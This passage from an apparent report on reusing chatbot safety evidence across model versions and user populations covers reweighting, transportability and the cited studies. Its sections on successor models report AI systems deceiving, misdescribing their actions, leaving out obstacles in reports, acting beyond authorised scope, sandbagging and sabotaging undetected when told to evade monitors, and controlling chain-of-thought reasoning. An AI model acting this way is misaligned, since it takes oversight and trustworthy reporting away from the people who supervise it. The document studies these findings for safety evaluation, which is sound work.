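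GPT-5's record could not have predicted this. Suppose the old chatbot in the running example had never done it in 300,000 turns. By the rule of three, the developer could be 95% confident that the old chatbot's rate was below 1 per 100,000. Although that bound would be correct for the old chatbot, a successor with GPT-5.4's rate would exceed it by a factor of more than 35 (own arithmetic).

The record may also omit a failure that was present in the old conversations because nobody had thought to look for it. If the developer has kept those conversations, it can define the new category and grade them again. Regrading cannot find a behaviour that only the new model has. Finding that requires examining the new model's own replies, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught calculator hacking before release.

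It is hard to tell from only four models how often new failures appear. Calculator hacking is the only significant new form of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic across those models. They audited about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for others and found none. The audit was designed to detect any new type that occurs at least 2.9 times per 100,000 conversations. A type at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That detection limit rests on the optimistic assumption that the audit detects every new type that appears at least ten times. They could check the audit's sensitivity on only one known case, which was fairly common.

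New failures seem more likely when a model can do new things. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a model built for long-running tasks after it caused incidents, then turned the failures into tests. Improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in later use. Turning failures into tests is sensible, but these tests came after the incidents. Records of short conversations would have given little warning, because some of these failures depend on where a long series of actions is heading, even when each action looks acceptable.

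### Fine-tuned models

A fine-tuned model can behave quite differently from its parent, even though it starts from the same weights. In difficult self-harm conversations, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model gave unsafe replies 2.7 times as often as its parent, and only four of the 27 changes in ChatGPT were larger (own arithmetic). The comparison is loose, because the gpt-oss-safeguard figure comes from deliberately difficult prompts and the ChatGPT figures come from ordinary use, but it gives no sign that fine-tuning changes a model less than a new generation does.

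### When the successor tests worse

Developers usually expect a new model to be safer than the old one, and their tests can reinforce that expectation. OpenAI points out that it built one set of jailbreak prompts to defeat its earlier models, so those models score worse on it than GPT-6 Astra. Even without an attacker, if a developer collects prompts on which the old model failed, a new model with the same overall harm rate will tend to do better on them, because some of its failures will be on other prompts. If the new model does worse on such prompts, the developer should take the result seriously.

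OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the new models' safety as comparable to GPT-5's on difficult prompts from real use, but reports "light regressions" for GPT-5.1 Thinking on harassment, hate and sexual content. In ordinary use, the rate for hate then rose by a factor of 3.3 and the rate for harassment by a factor of 2.2, while the rate for sexual content fell. OpenAI had warned that error rates on the difficult prompts do not represent average traffic. The tests gave a useful warning for two of the three categories but were a poor guide to the size of the change.

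OpenAI also had some early data from real users, which it gathered by giving different users different models. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the difficult prompts for emotional reliance, meaning replies that encourage an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, but it did better with real users. OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the real-user result. For self-harm, the early data suggested an improvement with low confidence, and the later figures show almost no change, from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000. Small samples from real users can evidently correct a test result for some harms but add very little for others.

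More recent models show swings similar to those for hate. *OpenAI 公示 GPT-6.1 Terra 安全测试*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reproduces OpenAI's scores for several models on a safety test labelled "Production Chat". The Sol series scored 0.983 in version 5.6, 0.957 in version 6 and 0.987 in version 6.1. The gap to a perfect score therefore grew by a factor of 2.5, then shrank by a factor of 3.3 (own arithmetic).

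GPT-6 Sol did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the chat test but received fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of 48,690 matched tasks. Its developer could not have used one result to predict the other. In the simulation, GPT-6.1 Terra received 22 of these flags, which IT之家 reports as 42% fewer than GPT-6 Sol and 64% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, implying about 38 flags for GPT-6 Sol and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol (own arithmetic).

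Evidence from a sister model of the same generation can also mislead. In a coding test with several cooperating agents, GPT-6.1 Terra took unauthorised actions in 13.75% of runs (11 of 80), compared with 1.25% for GPT-6.1 Sol. A reader would not have expected such a difference from Terra's overall count of serious flags.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which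 she did not name. Both articles rely on the same Wall Street Journal report, so they are not independent evidence, and neither quantifies the decline.

The case is informative even without figures, because GPT-6 Astra had done well on the same kind of behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope and received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. Anyone who had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to do as well or better would have been wrong about the risk that led OpenAI to cancel the release.

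A likely reason is that OpenAI was trying to improve something else. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it is difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it inside its limits. OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, old evidence about a behaviour is less reliable when the new training rewards something that competes with that behaviour.

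For the next release, the predecessor's record was a good guide to most of the alignment results but a poor guide to some that would matter to users. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026, covers new versions of Astra and Sol. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes its finding that both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and they were less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI responded by changing when the models refuse high-risk requests.

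### When the new model is harder to monitor

GPT-6 Astra had worse *monitorability* than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Many safety checks depend on this reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting the monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text.

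These results mostly come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they do not show that Astra evades monitors in normal use. The other alignment tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol does. But the evasion results make comparisons with older models harder to interpret. If a new model reveals less in its reasoning, graders that rely on that reasoning may report a lower harm rate even though the model's behaviour hasn't improved.

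The GPT-5 data contain a possible example. The rate at which models wrote in their chain of thought that they were being tested fell from 10.3 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 to 2.2 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have suspected a test less often, or it may have suspected one just as often but mentioned it less. Williams and colleagues warn that future models could omit important steps from their reasoning or learn to hide their intentions. A developer can reduce this problem by also comparing the models on outcomes it can check without the chain of thought, such as whether an agent deleted a file without permission.

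## How much does a system's safety depend on who uses it?

In the running example, teenagers received harmful replies six times as often as adults, although both groups used the old chatbot. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since a 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 3.6 to 10 (own arithmetic).

The same model can cause different amounts of harm depending on who uses it, for three reasons. Users can make different requests, and some may ask about self-harm more often than others. They can word the same request differently, or write it in another language, and get a different reply. The same reply can also hurt one person more than another, because people differ in their health, money and support.

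A grader who reads only the conversation can detect differences in what people ask and how they word it, but not in how the replies affect them. If two people have identical conversations, the grader must give both the same score, even if the advice is harmless to one and dangerous to the other. So if the old chatbot's graders saw only text, the teenagers' rate of 80 per 100,000 leaves out any replies that were harmful only because a teenager was reading them.

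### Different requests

Models refuse harmful requests on some topics much more reliably than on others. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 2,680 harmful prompts covering 335 risks. A grader gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.00 on suicide and self-injury but 0.42 on advice in heavily regulated industries.

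Suppose one group of users sends nine harmful requests about self-injury for every one about regulated advice, and another group does the reverse. Haiku would average 0.94 with the first group and 0.48 with the second (own arithmetic). These averages don't measure performance in ordinary use, where most requests are harmless, but they show how much a change of topic can affect the score. This is also the kind of change that reweighting is best suited to correct.

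### Different wording and languages

Most of the research on wording compares languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the early findings. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages, which have little text for training models, and the share that got past the model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. Deng and colleagues then found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to produce harmful content, even when the user was not trying to obtain it.

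Much of this gap seems to have closed for the leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated Deng and colleagues' test, MultiJail, on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. Every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a gap of no more than 1% between high-resource and low-resource languages.

Smaller and open models have done less well in languages other than English. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe replies to none of 75 English prompts and to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%) in five other languages. By the rule of three, the English result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% (own arithmetic), so the gap could be much smaller. Software also did the translating and labelling. *RedVox* (2026), a test of eight speech models, found unsafe replies in 5.1% of cases in English and 10.0% in other languages. Open models accounted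 for most of the difference. The worst, Voxtral, reached 28% in Spanish and French, which have plenty of training text, so a shortage of it can't fully explain the difference.

Some models are less safe in English than in other languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million replies to the MultiJail prompts in ten languages. They tested 61 configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings, and 22 of them were least safe in English. Grok models gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, while GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. Correcting for replies that showed incomprehension changed Grok's failure rates by less than 1%, so failure to understand the Bengali prompts explains little of the difference.

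This makes it harder for a developer to apply safety evidence from one language to another, because a correction learned from one family of models could shift the estimate in the wrong direction for another family. Data on the same model in several languages are more useful. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model with separate terms for the general robustness of each configuration, the difficulty of each prompt and the difficulty of each language. When they left one language out of the fitting, the model's predictions for that language still ranked a random safe reply above a random unsafe one 87.5% of the time. Predictions from simple failure rates were unreliable in the same test.

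People who speak the same language also differ in how they converse. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), by researchers at Vals AI and Stanford, covers 32,555 simulated conversations between 18 chatbots and teenagers aged 13 to 17. The researchers started from 106 scenarios, varied how the teenager responded, and scored the chatbots on 22 safety criteria developed with input from clinicians. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, the chatbots failed to stay within safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse more often, by 10 to 12 percentage points. The increase appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots when they had no system prompt about teenage users.

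A test that stops after one reply would miss these failures. But the result can't explain the sixfold difference in the running example, because it compares teenagers who push back with teenagers who don't, not teenagers with adults.

### The same answer for different people

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure harm that depends on the reader. They chose four health themes, such as weight management, and four personal finance themes, such as debt. They had a language model use Reddit posts to write questions that anyone might ask, then selected six per theme, or 48 in all (own arithmetic). One was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan.

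People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented the user profiles. For each theme, they described clients of low, medium and high vulnerability using 14 characteristics, including age, income, debt, health and social network. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made each other worse, such as low income with chronic illness and isolation. The researchers kept three profiles for each level in each theme, 72 in all (own arithmetic).

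GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing a profile. OpenAI's o3 model then graded every answer twice, once for a generic user and once for a particular client whose profile it was given. Each time, it assessed how likely and how severe the harm would be and how good the answer's safeguards were, then gave an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The table shows the three models' average scores, calculated for this report.

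| Advice | Grader doesn't know the user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Health | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". For highly vulnerable users, giving the grader the user's profile lowered the score by 1.8 to 2.2 points for every model in both domains (my calculation). For low-vulnerability users, the scores given without the profile were slightly too low.

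In one case, the client asking about weight loss was a 17-year-old who had recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia. She got advice to eat a little less, weigh herself once or twice a week and measure her waist. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but it could trigger a relapse in someone recovering from an eating disorder. The suggestion that people with a history of disordered eating see a professional came only in the last line of the reply.

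A second case is less convincing. A father with irregular earnings of $18,000 a year and $3,500 of credit card debt asked what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues object that the reply told him to put the money into savings first, where it would earn about 4% while his debt cost him over 20%. But the reply's next step was to pay off high-interest debt. A month's delay would cost him about $50 (own arithmetic), a real but small loss.

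The size of the gap also depends partly on the grader's instructions, which allowed the grader to score one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for users of low vulnerability. If the grader always did this, removing the adjustment would shrink the gap for highly vulnerable users to between 0.8 and 1.2 points and could eliminate the advantage for users of low vulnerability (own arithmetic). No human experts checked the scores, and the profiles are not a representative sample of users. The study gives good reason to think that text-only grading overstates safety for vulnerable people, but its figures are too rough to convert into a harm rate.

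Users might close the gap themselves by mentioning their circumstances. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They ranked the facts in two ways, by how relevant professionals considered them and by how likely 100 regular chatbot users per theme said they would be to mention them. The choice of ranking made no significant difference, since the two lists largely overlapped. With the five most relevant facts, the gap for highly vulnerable users fell to 0.7–0.9 points in finance and 1.3–1.4 points in health. The grader's one-point adjustment could account for all of the remaining gap in finance, but not all of it in health.

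### What people do with a good answer

A reply that looks safe when judged by itself can also fail because the user misreads or ignores it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Each participant read medical scenarios written by doctors, then said what kind of care was needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms.

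When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. They did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The models alone chose the right care in 56.3% of cases, while participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

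In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time on average. About 26 percentage points were therefore lost before the model named the condition, and at least another 34 were lost between the model's reply and the participant's final answer (own arithmetic). Incomplete descriptions caused part of the early loss. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only some of the relevant information. Wording also affected the replies. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

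A grader can see from the transcript that the dark-room advice was dangerous. But the bigger problem came later, when participants failed to pick the right condition from the model's suggestions, only about a third of which were correct. The researchers had to ask participants what they had concluded to measure this.

Simulated users were a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient, the model named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its successes and failures across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. This is a reason to be cautious about the simulated teenagers in *SAFE-Teen*, although that test scored the chatbots' replies rather than the users' decisions.

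The models in the trial date from 2024, and the participants were not ill themselves. Newer models may ask better questions. They could also give better answers on their own without helping users more than the older models did, which would widen the gap between the models' results alone and the results of people using them.

Users with training may need less protection. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment, the odds of treatment failure were somewhat lower with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant, and independent reviewers found no sign of harm. The two trials differ in too many ways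 to isolate the effect of training, but a developer whose system has a good record with clinicians should not assume that the public will do as well with it.

### A contrasting case: populations of AI models

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) also compares safety across populations, but its populations consist entirely of AI models. In each game, three agents running on the same model had to contribute enough resources to reach a shared target. If they fell short, a rule determined which agents were eliminated. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models, five rules and 228 combinations of resources and targets.

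The safest rule depended on the model. Eliminating the richest agent worked best for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 9% of its agents under that rule. The same rule was the worst of the five for four other models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 58%. For every model except Gemini 3 Pro, the safest rule was to eliminate nobody until the end, and then eliminate everybody if the group had missed its target.

This shows how a safeguard that performs best in one population can perform worst in another, but the populations here are different models, so it is not evidence about human users. One negative result carried over much better across models. Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule in any of the 228 combinations for any model. Earlier tests may be more reliable for ruling out a bad safeguard than for choosing the best one.

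### Would a strict enough policy protect everyone?

A developer might argue that a strict enough general policy removes the need to know its users. There is decent evidence for this when the content is something nobody should receive. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, the language gap nearly disappeared, which suggests that safeguards can work about equally well for speakers of very different languages. Zhang and colleagues found that models which refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse the others, so general strictness seems to be a real property of a model.

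In the most extreme example, *AIR-BENCH Live* gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 a perfect overall score of 1.00 in all four languages because a moderation filter blocked every prompt before it reached them. The scores therefore don't measure the safety of the models themselves. Every prompt in the test was harmful, so a filter that blocked all requests would have scored just as well. The result shows that a filter can stop these requests, but not that people could still use the product for legitimate ones.

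To count as general, a policy also has to work in languages other than English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety training in English alone does not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Safety training carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

A strict policy can help even if it leaves the groups unequal, because misjudging the mix of users does little damage when harm rates are low enough. Suppose the policy cut both harm rates in the running example by a factor of ten, to 1.3 per 100,000 for adults and 8 for teenagers. Teenagers would still have six times the adults' rate, but raising their share of the turns from a tenth to a half would add only about 2.7 harmful replies per 100,000, compared with about 27 under the old policy (own arithmetic).

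The argument is much weaker for advice that is good for most people and bad for some. A chatbot could protect the 17-year-old by refusal alone only if it stopped giving anyone ordinary advice about losing weight. A better general policy would be to ask about eating disorders before giving a plan, or at least to put the warning first. The experiment with added facts suggests that asking would help but would probably not be enough for health advice. A developer that expects half its turns to come from teenagers should therefore also test ordinary advice on diet, sleep and medication, with graders who know the user is a teenager.

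## When can old results be reweighted to fit new users?

The old chatbot's overall harm rate of 20 per 100,000 turns is a poor forecast for a successor with far more teenage users. But the old record also gives a separate rate for each age group, so the developer can combine these rates in the new proportions. This method is called *standardisation*, and demographers have used it for about a century, as Pearl and Bareinboim note in *External Validity* (2014). The formula is:

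target harm rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of turns in the target × group's harm rate in the source)

If half of the new turns come from adults and half from teenagers, the estimate is 0.5 × 13.3 + 0.5 × 80 = 46.7 per 100,000.

Before release, the new shares are also only a forecast. Each 10-percentage-point increase in teenagers' share of turns raises the estimate by 6.7, so it would be 40 if teenagers accounted for 40% of turns and 53 at 60% (own arithmetic).

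### Weighting each record

The developer can get the same answer by weighting each old turn by its group's share in the target divided by the group's share in the source. The table shows the calculation for the running example (own arithmetic).

| Group | Old share | New share | Weight | Weighted turns | Weighted harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90% | 50% | 0.556 | 150,000 | 20 |
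| Teenagers | 10% | 50% | 5 | 150,000 | 120 |
| All users | 100% | 100% | | 300,000 | 140 |

Dividing 140 by 300,000 gives 46.7 per 100,000 again. With only two groups, weighting has no advantage over the formula. Weighting becomes useful when a developer wants to adjust for age, language, country and topic at once, because many combinations of these will contain too few turns to give a reliable rate.

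Medical statisticians have the same problem when the patients in a trial differ from the patients who will get the treatment. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, explain how to calculate weights from many characteristics. The analyst puts the trial's participants and a sample of the target population into one dataset, then fits a model that predicts from a person's characteristics the probability *p* that he or she was in the trial. Each participant's weight is (1 − *p*)/*p*, known as the *inverse odds* of participation. (In a trial, the analyst also divides by the probability of receiving the treatment that the person received. A harm rate for a single chatbot doesn't need this step.)

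In the running example, the developer could combine the 300,000 old turns with the pilot's 20,000, 10,000 from each group. The inverse odds are 10,000/270,000, or 0.037, for adults and 10,000/30,000, or 0.333, for teenagers. These are smaller than the weights in the table, but a teenager's turn still counts nine times as much as an adult's. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the same estimate as before, 46.7 (own arithmetic).

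The calculation uses the new users' characteristics but not the replies they received. A developer could therefore do the calculation before grading any replies from the new system, as long as the developer knew roughly who the new users would be.

### The cost in precision

Reweighting makes the estimate depend heavily on a small part of the old record. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision:

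effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the old chatbot, this comes to 300,000² / (270,000 × 0.556² + 30,000 × 5²), or 108,000 turns. That is 36% of the original record (own arithmetic).

Even this figure is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that every group has the same harm rate. Teenagers have both the large weights and the high harm rate, so chance variation in their results affects the estimate more than the formula allows for. Calculated directly, the estimate's standard deviation is 8.2 per 100,000, or about 18% of its value. A count of 32 events would have the same relative error, so the 60 old harmful replies give about as much precision as 32 from the target system, which would take about 69,000 turns to produce at the new rate. The 95% interval for the estimate runs from about 33 to 66 per 100,000 (own arithmetic, treating turns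 as independent).

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 24 harmful replies to teenagers. Ten times as many adult turns would raise the old record's effective events only from 32.1 to 32.6, while twice as many teenage turns would raise them to 63 (own arithmetic). A developer that expects to open its product to a new group should therefore start keeping that group's data early, even if it has to grade fewer conversations with everyone else.

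The precision lost by reweighting can outweigh the benefit of removing bias. Dahabreh and colleagues simulated trials in which participation depended strongly on a characteristic that changed the treatment's effect. In populations of 2,000 with about 200 trial participants, the unadjusted trial result had a mean squared error of 0.67, compared with 1.13 for inverse-odds weighting. With about 1,000 participants, weighting had the lower error, at 0.25 compared with 0.45 (our calculation from their figures for bias and variance). The weighted figures are for weights divided by their sum. Without that step, the variance in the smaller trials was about four times as large, so Dahabreh and colleagues recommend always including it.

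One compromise is to weaken the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses this as a response to the instability of full weighting in small samples, but points out that choosing a single power ignores the uncertainty about how much correction is best. In the running example, taking square roots of the weights would give an estimate of 30 per 100,000 and an effective sample size of 80% of the old turns. But if the correct answer is 46.7, this estimate is biased low by 16.7, and its mean squared error is more than four times that of full weighting (own arithmetic). The old chatbot has enough turns from teenagers for the full correction to be worthwhile.

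An analyst can also use an outcome model, which predicts each person's result from their characteristics, and average the predictions over the target population. *Doubly robust* methods combine this with weighting and give the right answer in large samples if either the outcome model or the weighting model is correct. In the smallest simulated trials, estimates from the outcome model had a variance of 0.08 and those from doubly robust methods had variances between 0.15 and 0.26, all far below the variance from weighting alone. However, every model in these simulations had the correct form. A developer with 60 harmful replies would struggle to fit a good outcome model with more than a few characteristics.

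### What must stay the same

Reweighting corrects for *covariate shift*. Covariates are the characteristics an analyst uses to describe people or cases. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) defines covariate shift as a difference in the mix of covariates between source and target when the relationship between covariates and outcomes is the same. In the running example, teenagers' share of turns changes while their harm rate stays at 80 per 100,000. Dahabreh and colleagues call the equivalent assumption for trials strong and untestable when the target population has no outcome data.

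**Users within a group may differ in ways that change the result.** Suppose, using invented figures, that 16- and 17-year-olds accounted for 25,000 of the old teenage turns and 12 of the harmful replies, a rate of 48 per 100,000. Younger teenagers accounted for the other 5,000 turns and 12 harmful replies, a rate of 240. If the new chatbot's teenage turns come equally from both age bands, the teenage rate rises to 144 and the overall rate to 79 (own arithmetic). A developer that recorded only "adult" and "teenager" would still calculate an overall rate of 46.7 and could not detect the error from its data.

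More groups would help with this, but each would contain fewer events. Dahabreh and colleagues recommend including characteristics that predict the outcome. A characteristic that strongly predicts who is in the trial but is unrelated to the outcome only makes the weights more variable.

**A group may be missing from the old record.** Suppose the new product also admits children under 13, who account for 10% of turns, while adults and teenagers account for 45% each. The old chatbot had no users under 13, so their weight would be 10% divided by zero, and there are no old turns to apply it to. The developer knows only that adults and teenagers together contribute 42 per 100,000 to the overall rate and that children add a tenth of their own unknown rate. If that rate were 180 per 100,000, the total would be 60 per 100,000 (own arithmetic).

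Having very little data on a group is nearly as bad as having none. If the old record included 100 turns from children, each would have a weight of about 300. The overall estimate would be 42 if none of those turns drew a harmful reply and about 142 if one did (own arithmetic). Capping the weights would make the estimate steadier, but it would then describe a population with fewer children than the real one. An outcome model would give an estimate even with no data on children, but only by assuming that the pattern among older users also holds for children, which nobody has checked. Dahabreh and colleagues instead advise restricting the target population to people who could have joined the trial. A developer could do the same by limiting its safety claim to users aged 13 and over and gathering separate evidence on children.

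**The rates within groups may change.** The successor runs on a new model, which could double or halve the teenage rate, making the overall rate 87 or 27 respectively (own arithmetic). A developer can also change the product for one group while keeping the model. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began moving every user it detects as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. Harm rates from before that change might overestimate the current rates for teenagers, at least for the harms the new version is meant to prevent.

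So 46.7 is an estimate of how often the *old* chatbot would have failed with the *new* users. Using it as a forecast for the successor requires a further assumption about the effect of changing the model.

### Drawing the differences between populations

Transportability theory is about when a finding from one population can be carried over to another. Pearl and Bareinboim argue that the answer depends on why the populations differ, which the data alone often can't reveal. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results will be applied in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment's effect at each age is the same in both cities, reweighting by age gives the right answer.

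Now suppose that neither city's data include age, but both include language skill, which is related to age but does not itself affect the outcome. Skill levels differ between the cities, and two explanations can fit the same data. If the cities have the same age distribution but New Yorkers learn earlier, the Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the unadjusted result would be wrong.

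A chatbot developer could easily make this mistake. Suppose the developer doesn't know users' ages and treats homework questions as a sign that a user is a teenager. It then advertises the new chatbot to parents who want help with their children's homework. Homework questions become more common, so reweighting by them raises the estimated harm rate, even though there are no more teenagers than before.

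Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions visible with *selection diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and squares mark where two populations may differ. In a small diagram for the running example, an arrow runs from "user's age" to "harmful reply", and a square labelled "different users" points to "user's age". No square points to "harmful reply", which means that at any given age, harmful replies are equally likely in both systems. The only route from the square to "harmful reply" passes through age, so reweighting by age is enough.

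The new model adds a second square to the diagram, with an arrow pointing directly to "harmful reply". No user characteristic lies between this square and the outcome, so reweighting by user characteristics cannot correct for the change of model. Reweighting also fails if the new users differ in some unrecorded way that affects harmful replies, such as how often they are in distress.

The theory also shows why developers should be careful with characteristics that the chatbot affects. For instance, long conversations may produce more harmful replies, but a new model may also make conversations longer. The future share of long conversations then depends on the model as well as its users, so a developer can't learn it from a survey of future users. The topic of a user's first message is safer to use, because the user writes that message before the model replies.

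Pearl and Bareinboim developed their theory for the effects of treatments, but they say it can also help carry statistical findings from one observational study to another. The theory requires the analyst to know, at least roughly, where two populations may differ, and it does not deal with measurement error or small samples. For a developer, it is probably most useful as a check before doing the arithmetic. Anyone proposing to reuse old results can draw the diagram, and colleagues can then argue about which differences between the populations it leaves out.

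### How strong would a hidden trait have to be?

The developer can't rule out an unrecorded difference between old and new users, but it can calculate how large the difference would have to be to change its decision. Suppose it won't release the chatbot if the estimated harm rate is above 60 per 100,000. If the adult rate stays at 13.3, the overall rate reaches 60 when the teenage rate reaches 106.7, a third higher than the old rate of 80 (own arithmetic).

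Acute distress is one trait that could cause such an increase. Suppose users in acute distress produced 10% of the old chatbot's teenage turns and will produce a larger share of the new chatbot's. The table shows how many times as high the harm rate in those turns would have to be, compared with other teenage turns, for the overall rate to reach 60 (own arithmetic).

| Share of new teenage turns with the trait | Harm rate with the trait, compared with other teenage turns |
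|---|---|
| 20% | 6 times as high |
| 30% | 3 times as high |
| 40% | 2.3 times as high |
| 50% | 1.9 times as high |

As a check on the second row, old rates of 66.7 without the trait and 200 with it average to 80 when 10% of turns have the trait and 106.7 when 30% do. If the share rose only from 10% to 13%, no difference in harm rates could produce that increase, because even if every harmful reply had gone to distressed users, the teenage rate would rise by only 30%.

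Statisticians call this a *sensitivity analysis*. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) describes a more general version for trials, in which the analyst specifies a *bias function*, the difference between source and target that remains within each recorded group. In the running example, a function of zero for adults and 26.7 for teenagers would raise the overall rate by 13.3, exactly to the limit. *Sensitivity analysis for transportability in multi-study, multi-outcome settings* (2023) also considers bounds for the function, for analysts who don't want to commit to one value. For example, if the new teenage rate could be between 60 and 120, the overall rate could be between 37 and 67 (own arithmetic). *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, using an assumed strength of the omitted variables to calculate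 bounds on a model's performance in a new setting.

The calculation doesn't show whether the hidden trait exists, so the developer still has to judge whether an increase of a third is plausible. In this example it is, because teenagers who start using a chatbot after a marketing campaign could easily differ that much from those who found it by themselves. Sampling error is also a problem, since the interval of 33 to 66 already includes 60. The old record therefore gives only weak support for the claim that the rate would stay below the limit, even if the model had not changed. The conclusion would be much stronger with a limit of 200, because the teenage rate would have to be almost five times as high as before to overturn it (own arithmetic).

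### What can a developer know about its users?

So far, the example has assumed that the developer knows which turns came from teenagers. Most chatbot companies have to rely on the age users give or guess it from their behavior. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals it uses: the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up, though OpenAI acknowledges that the prediction isn't perfect.

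People also find it hard to judge age from text. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026), 50 untrained adults read 40 deliberately difficult dialogues and judged whether the user was a minor. They were right 72.6% of the time overall and 54.8% on boundary cases. Voices may not help much either. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini's estimates of children's ages were off by an average of 1.5 years, compared with 1.1 years for guessing that every child was seven.

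Press coverage has focused on minors whom the system mistakes for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that this at times happened in about 12% of cases, when ChatGPT had around 100 million weekly users under 18. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

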